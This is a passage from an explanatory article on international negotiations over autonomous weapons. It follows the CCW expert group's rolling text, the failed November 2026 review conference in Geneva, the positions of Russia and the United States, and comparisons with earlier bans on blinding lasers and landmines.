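In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The group had three years, its longest mandate so far, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive versions of a single draft, known as the rolling text.

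Two disputes over wording took up much of the talks in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In one, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate. Armies mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, so a government might argue that a weapon built to destroy radars is not lethal, even if it kills the radar's crew.

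The other dispute was over the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". American policy calls for human judgement over the use of force and leaves out the word "control". For example, a commander who sends a drone to search a valley for an hour has exercised judgement, but perhaps nobody controls the drone during that hour. At a meeting in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and all systems that do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

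Procedural disputes also hindered the talks. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the 2025 annual meeting of all the parties lasted 31 minutes because they had accepted its president on the condition that there be no general debate.

Support for negotiations nevertheless grew. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter and favours a treaty, called the report heavily watered-down.

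### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments want a treaty that prohibits certain autonomous weapons and sets conditions for the rest. The ICRC also recommends this, and would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. Under its proposal, armies could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit what the weapons attack, where and for how long.

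Protocol IV has the same two-part structure. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind and requires precautions with all others. The disagreement in Geneva is therefore more about which weapons to ban than about the structure itself.

| Text | What makes a weapon prohibited | How others might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV | Its makers designed it to blind | Sales leaflets, specifications, tests |
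| The experts' rolling text | No army could use it lawfully | Mostly from the owner's own legal review |
| The ICRC's proposal | Its effects are unpredictable, or it targets people | Tests, and the kinds of target in its software |

The wording of Protocol IV would be hard to copy for AI weapons. Norinco advertised blinding as a purpose of its laser, but autonomy is usually a means to some other purpose, such as hitting a tank after jamming has cut the radio link. If a treaty banned weapons "specifically designed" to attack without human approval, a manufacturer could say that it had designed its drone to attack with human approval and added the automatic mode as a backup.

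The rolling text avoids this problem but has a different one. It would prohibit weapons that no army can use lawfully, and using those is already illegal, so the prohibitions would add no new limits on use. Protocol IV required more of the military powers, since US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding soldiers with lasers was lawful. A treaty could still be worth having, because it would settle which weapons are unlawful, and because the conditions in its second part might go beyond existing law.

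### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have done much better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In July 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and to regulate all others. That December the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4. A second passed by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and led to two days of consultations in New York the following May.

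In 2025 another resolution had the support of 156 states. It called on the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. These Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so none obliged any government to negotiate.

American policy changed after 2024, when the United States voted for a separate resolution on military uses of AI. A year later it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. The second resolution mainly arranged a three-day meeting to exchange views, but the American delegation objected that it risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of the technology.

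### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the next review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would follow. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join. Ireland, which led the group, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reported that the United States wanted a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding text.

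The conference stalled on its first day when Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, who include the ICRC and campaign groups, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute mattered because observers are one of the main ways outside experts reach the delegates. In 1995, for example, the ICRC brought a specialist in laser eye injuries to Vienna.

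*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. On Tuesday Pakistan's delegation said the convention's credibility depended on the decision. The proposal then lost its content step by step.

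| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then a mixed instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
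| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

On Thursday evening, all the important words in the draft were in square brackets, which mark text that somebody has not accepted. Delegates had also argued about what a protocol would do. The draft now suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

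Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled people, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. That night the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and by 2 a.m. the text no longer settled whether the result would be binding. Russia still refused it, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The talks ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

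The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the concessions made during the night could not have produced even a weak negotiating mandate. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) therefore attributes the failure to Russia. Løvold blames the United States as well, because it had spent the week weakening the text and got the result it wanted.

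The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, Jurist reports. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The group's successive mandates partly support his view. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself. But "elaborate" commits governments only to drafting a text, not to seeking a treaty. Any party can prevent the experts from finishing or later refuse to make the result binding.

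The outcome missed Guterres's deadline, as Mills (2026) noted in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. The CCW's parties have now gone 30 years without restricting another weapon. They did adopt a fifth protocol in 2003, but it mainly deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### What the objectors say

Russia, the United States and Israel all argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States would largely leave each country to set its own controls in line with that law, and prefers voluntary standards to a treaty.

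Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In October 2026 its Foreign Ministry said it would not support an immediate ban or the efforts of "radically minded states", Kommersant reported. After the conference, Kommersant wrote that Russia, the United States, Israel and several others considered the demands premature and excessive.

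Most governments replied that nobody had written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Delegates in 1995 had also disagreed about what existing law covered, but they adopted a protocol anyway.

If existing law is enough, the objectors should lose little by accepting a treaty that mostly restates it. By Thursday evening the draft described a treaty close to that, and Russia still would not negotiate. It may have feared that talks would produce stricter rules than the mandate suggested. The objectors could also reasonably worry that a careful army would follow a new rule while its enemy ignored it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes governments trying to restrain their own military AI without giving a less scrupulous opponent something to exploit.

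The American position also reflects a change of attitude in Washington. In September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", a phrase that CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes. He was not talking about the CCW, but the Pentagon of 1995, which gave up its blinding lasers partly to set an example, would probably not have described itself this way.

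### Weapons already in use

News reports often say that armies already use AI weapons, but the phrase covers very different machines. A Reuters story in The Moscow Times said that "semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons" had been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which does not mean that a machine selected the targets. The ICRC's definition helps to separate the cases because it depends on who selects the target and triggers the attack.

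| What the machine does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|
| Suggests targets to officers, who decide | No |
| Steers itself, or follows a target that an operator has picked | No |
| Explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, as a mine does | Yes |
| Shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches | Yes |
| Circles over an area and attacks whatever matches a stored profile | Yes |

Apart from mines, armies have mostly used autonomous weapons cautiously. The ICRC finds that autonomous weapons generally attack military objects, usually where there are no civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them and can intervene. But it sees these limits weakening, as armies invest in more mobile weapons with a wider range of targets.

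Many of the drones described as AI weapons in Ukraine belong in the second row. The operator chooses a vehicle on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming then cuts the link. Battlefield robots in Ukraine "remain firmly under human control", according to an article carried by Newswav. But the step to the last row may be small, because software that can follow a tank can often be adapted to look for one.

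The best-known report of a weapon attacking people without human control comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that these drones could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had attacked in this mode or killed anybody. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve every attack.

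Public evidence therefore shows that militaries have long used autonomous weapons against missiles and radars, and that they increasingly use partly autonomous weapons against soldiers. Evidence that AI has selected and killed people without human approval is limited. That might well be true even if it happened often, because the army that launched the weapon may be the only one that can tell whether a human approved the attack.

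### Why 1995 did not repeat itself

The campaign against autonomous weapons has more government support than the campaign against blinding lasers had. In January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol, while in November 2026 campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to one. But the United States was the only declared opponent of the laser protocol in 1995, and it dropped its opposition within months.

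The Pentagon could do that because its officers had little use for blinding lasers, but they have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine both depend on drones in their current war. A government that accepted strict rules now would have to change weapons that its soldiers are using or expect to receive soon, whereas the American army had only ordered its first 50 blinding lasers.

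Autonomous weapons have also been harder to define than blinding lasers were. The laser negotiators disagreed about some of the wording, but everybody knew roughly which devices they meant. The expert group on autonomous weapons did not reach a working characterisation until September 2026.

Much of the relevant technology also comes from private companies, so a government turned down by one developer can often buy from another. Developers' opinions had little visible effect in Geneva. Thousands of researchers had asked for a ban, but the Russian delegation still would not accept the word "negotiate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained afterwards of "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years".

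### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. States have done this before, with landmines. The review conference that banned blinding lasers failed to agree on them, and another session in May 1996 only tightened the existing rules. That October, Canada invited willing governments to come back and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines within 14 months. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote to decide, so no single state could veto the text. The United States asked for exceptions, failed to get them and left. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

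A similar process led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Another route is the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

The drawback is that the objectors stay out. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the bans on landmines or cluster munitions. Such a treaty can still influence them, and the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. But this influence is limited. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, which is partly why five of its neighbours decided to leave the landmine treaty.

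A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW will produce. It might include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. If France and Germany joined, it would bind two important arms producers, and a ban on transfers would close part of the market to countries outside the treaty. But European governments would be accepting limits that did not apply to Russia, whose army worries them most. Some that support negotiations that include Russia might therefore hesitate to sign a treaty without it.

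### Voluntary declarations and nuclear launch

Even non-binding promises have become harder to obtain. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI endorsed a declaration of principles (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). The United States and China did not, though both had endorsed a modest statement at the first of these summits, in 2023. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* advises medium-sized powers to continue the summits and not worry too much about whether the two attend.

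Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Leaders are unlikely to want a computer to make this decision, so they give up little by making the promise, much as the superpowers gave up little by keeping bombs out of orbit. The promise includes no verification, and it leaves armies free to use AI in the warning systems that would inform a president. It also does not limit the weapons themselves. Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise theirs.

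In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, reported by Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a general principle that does not mention weapons. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

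Bessent's version would rule out any weapon that uses AI to choose its own targets if read strictly, but would allow all of them if read loosely, because an officer who launches such a weapon has been involved. The two governments have not said which reading they accept. In the same month, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing negotiations on a treaty that might have settled the question.
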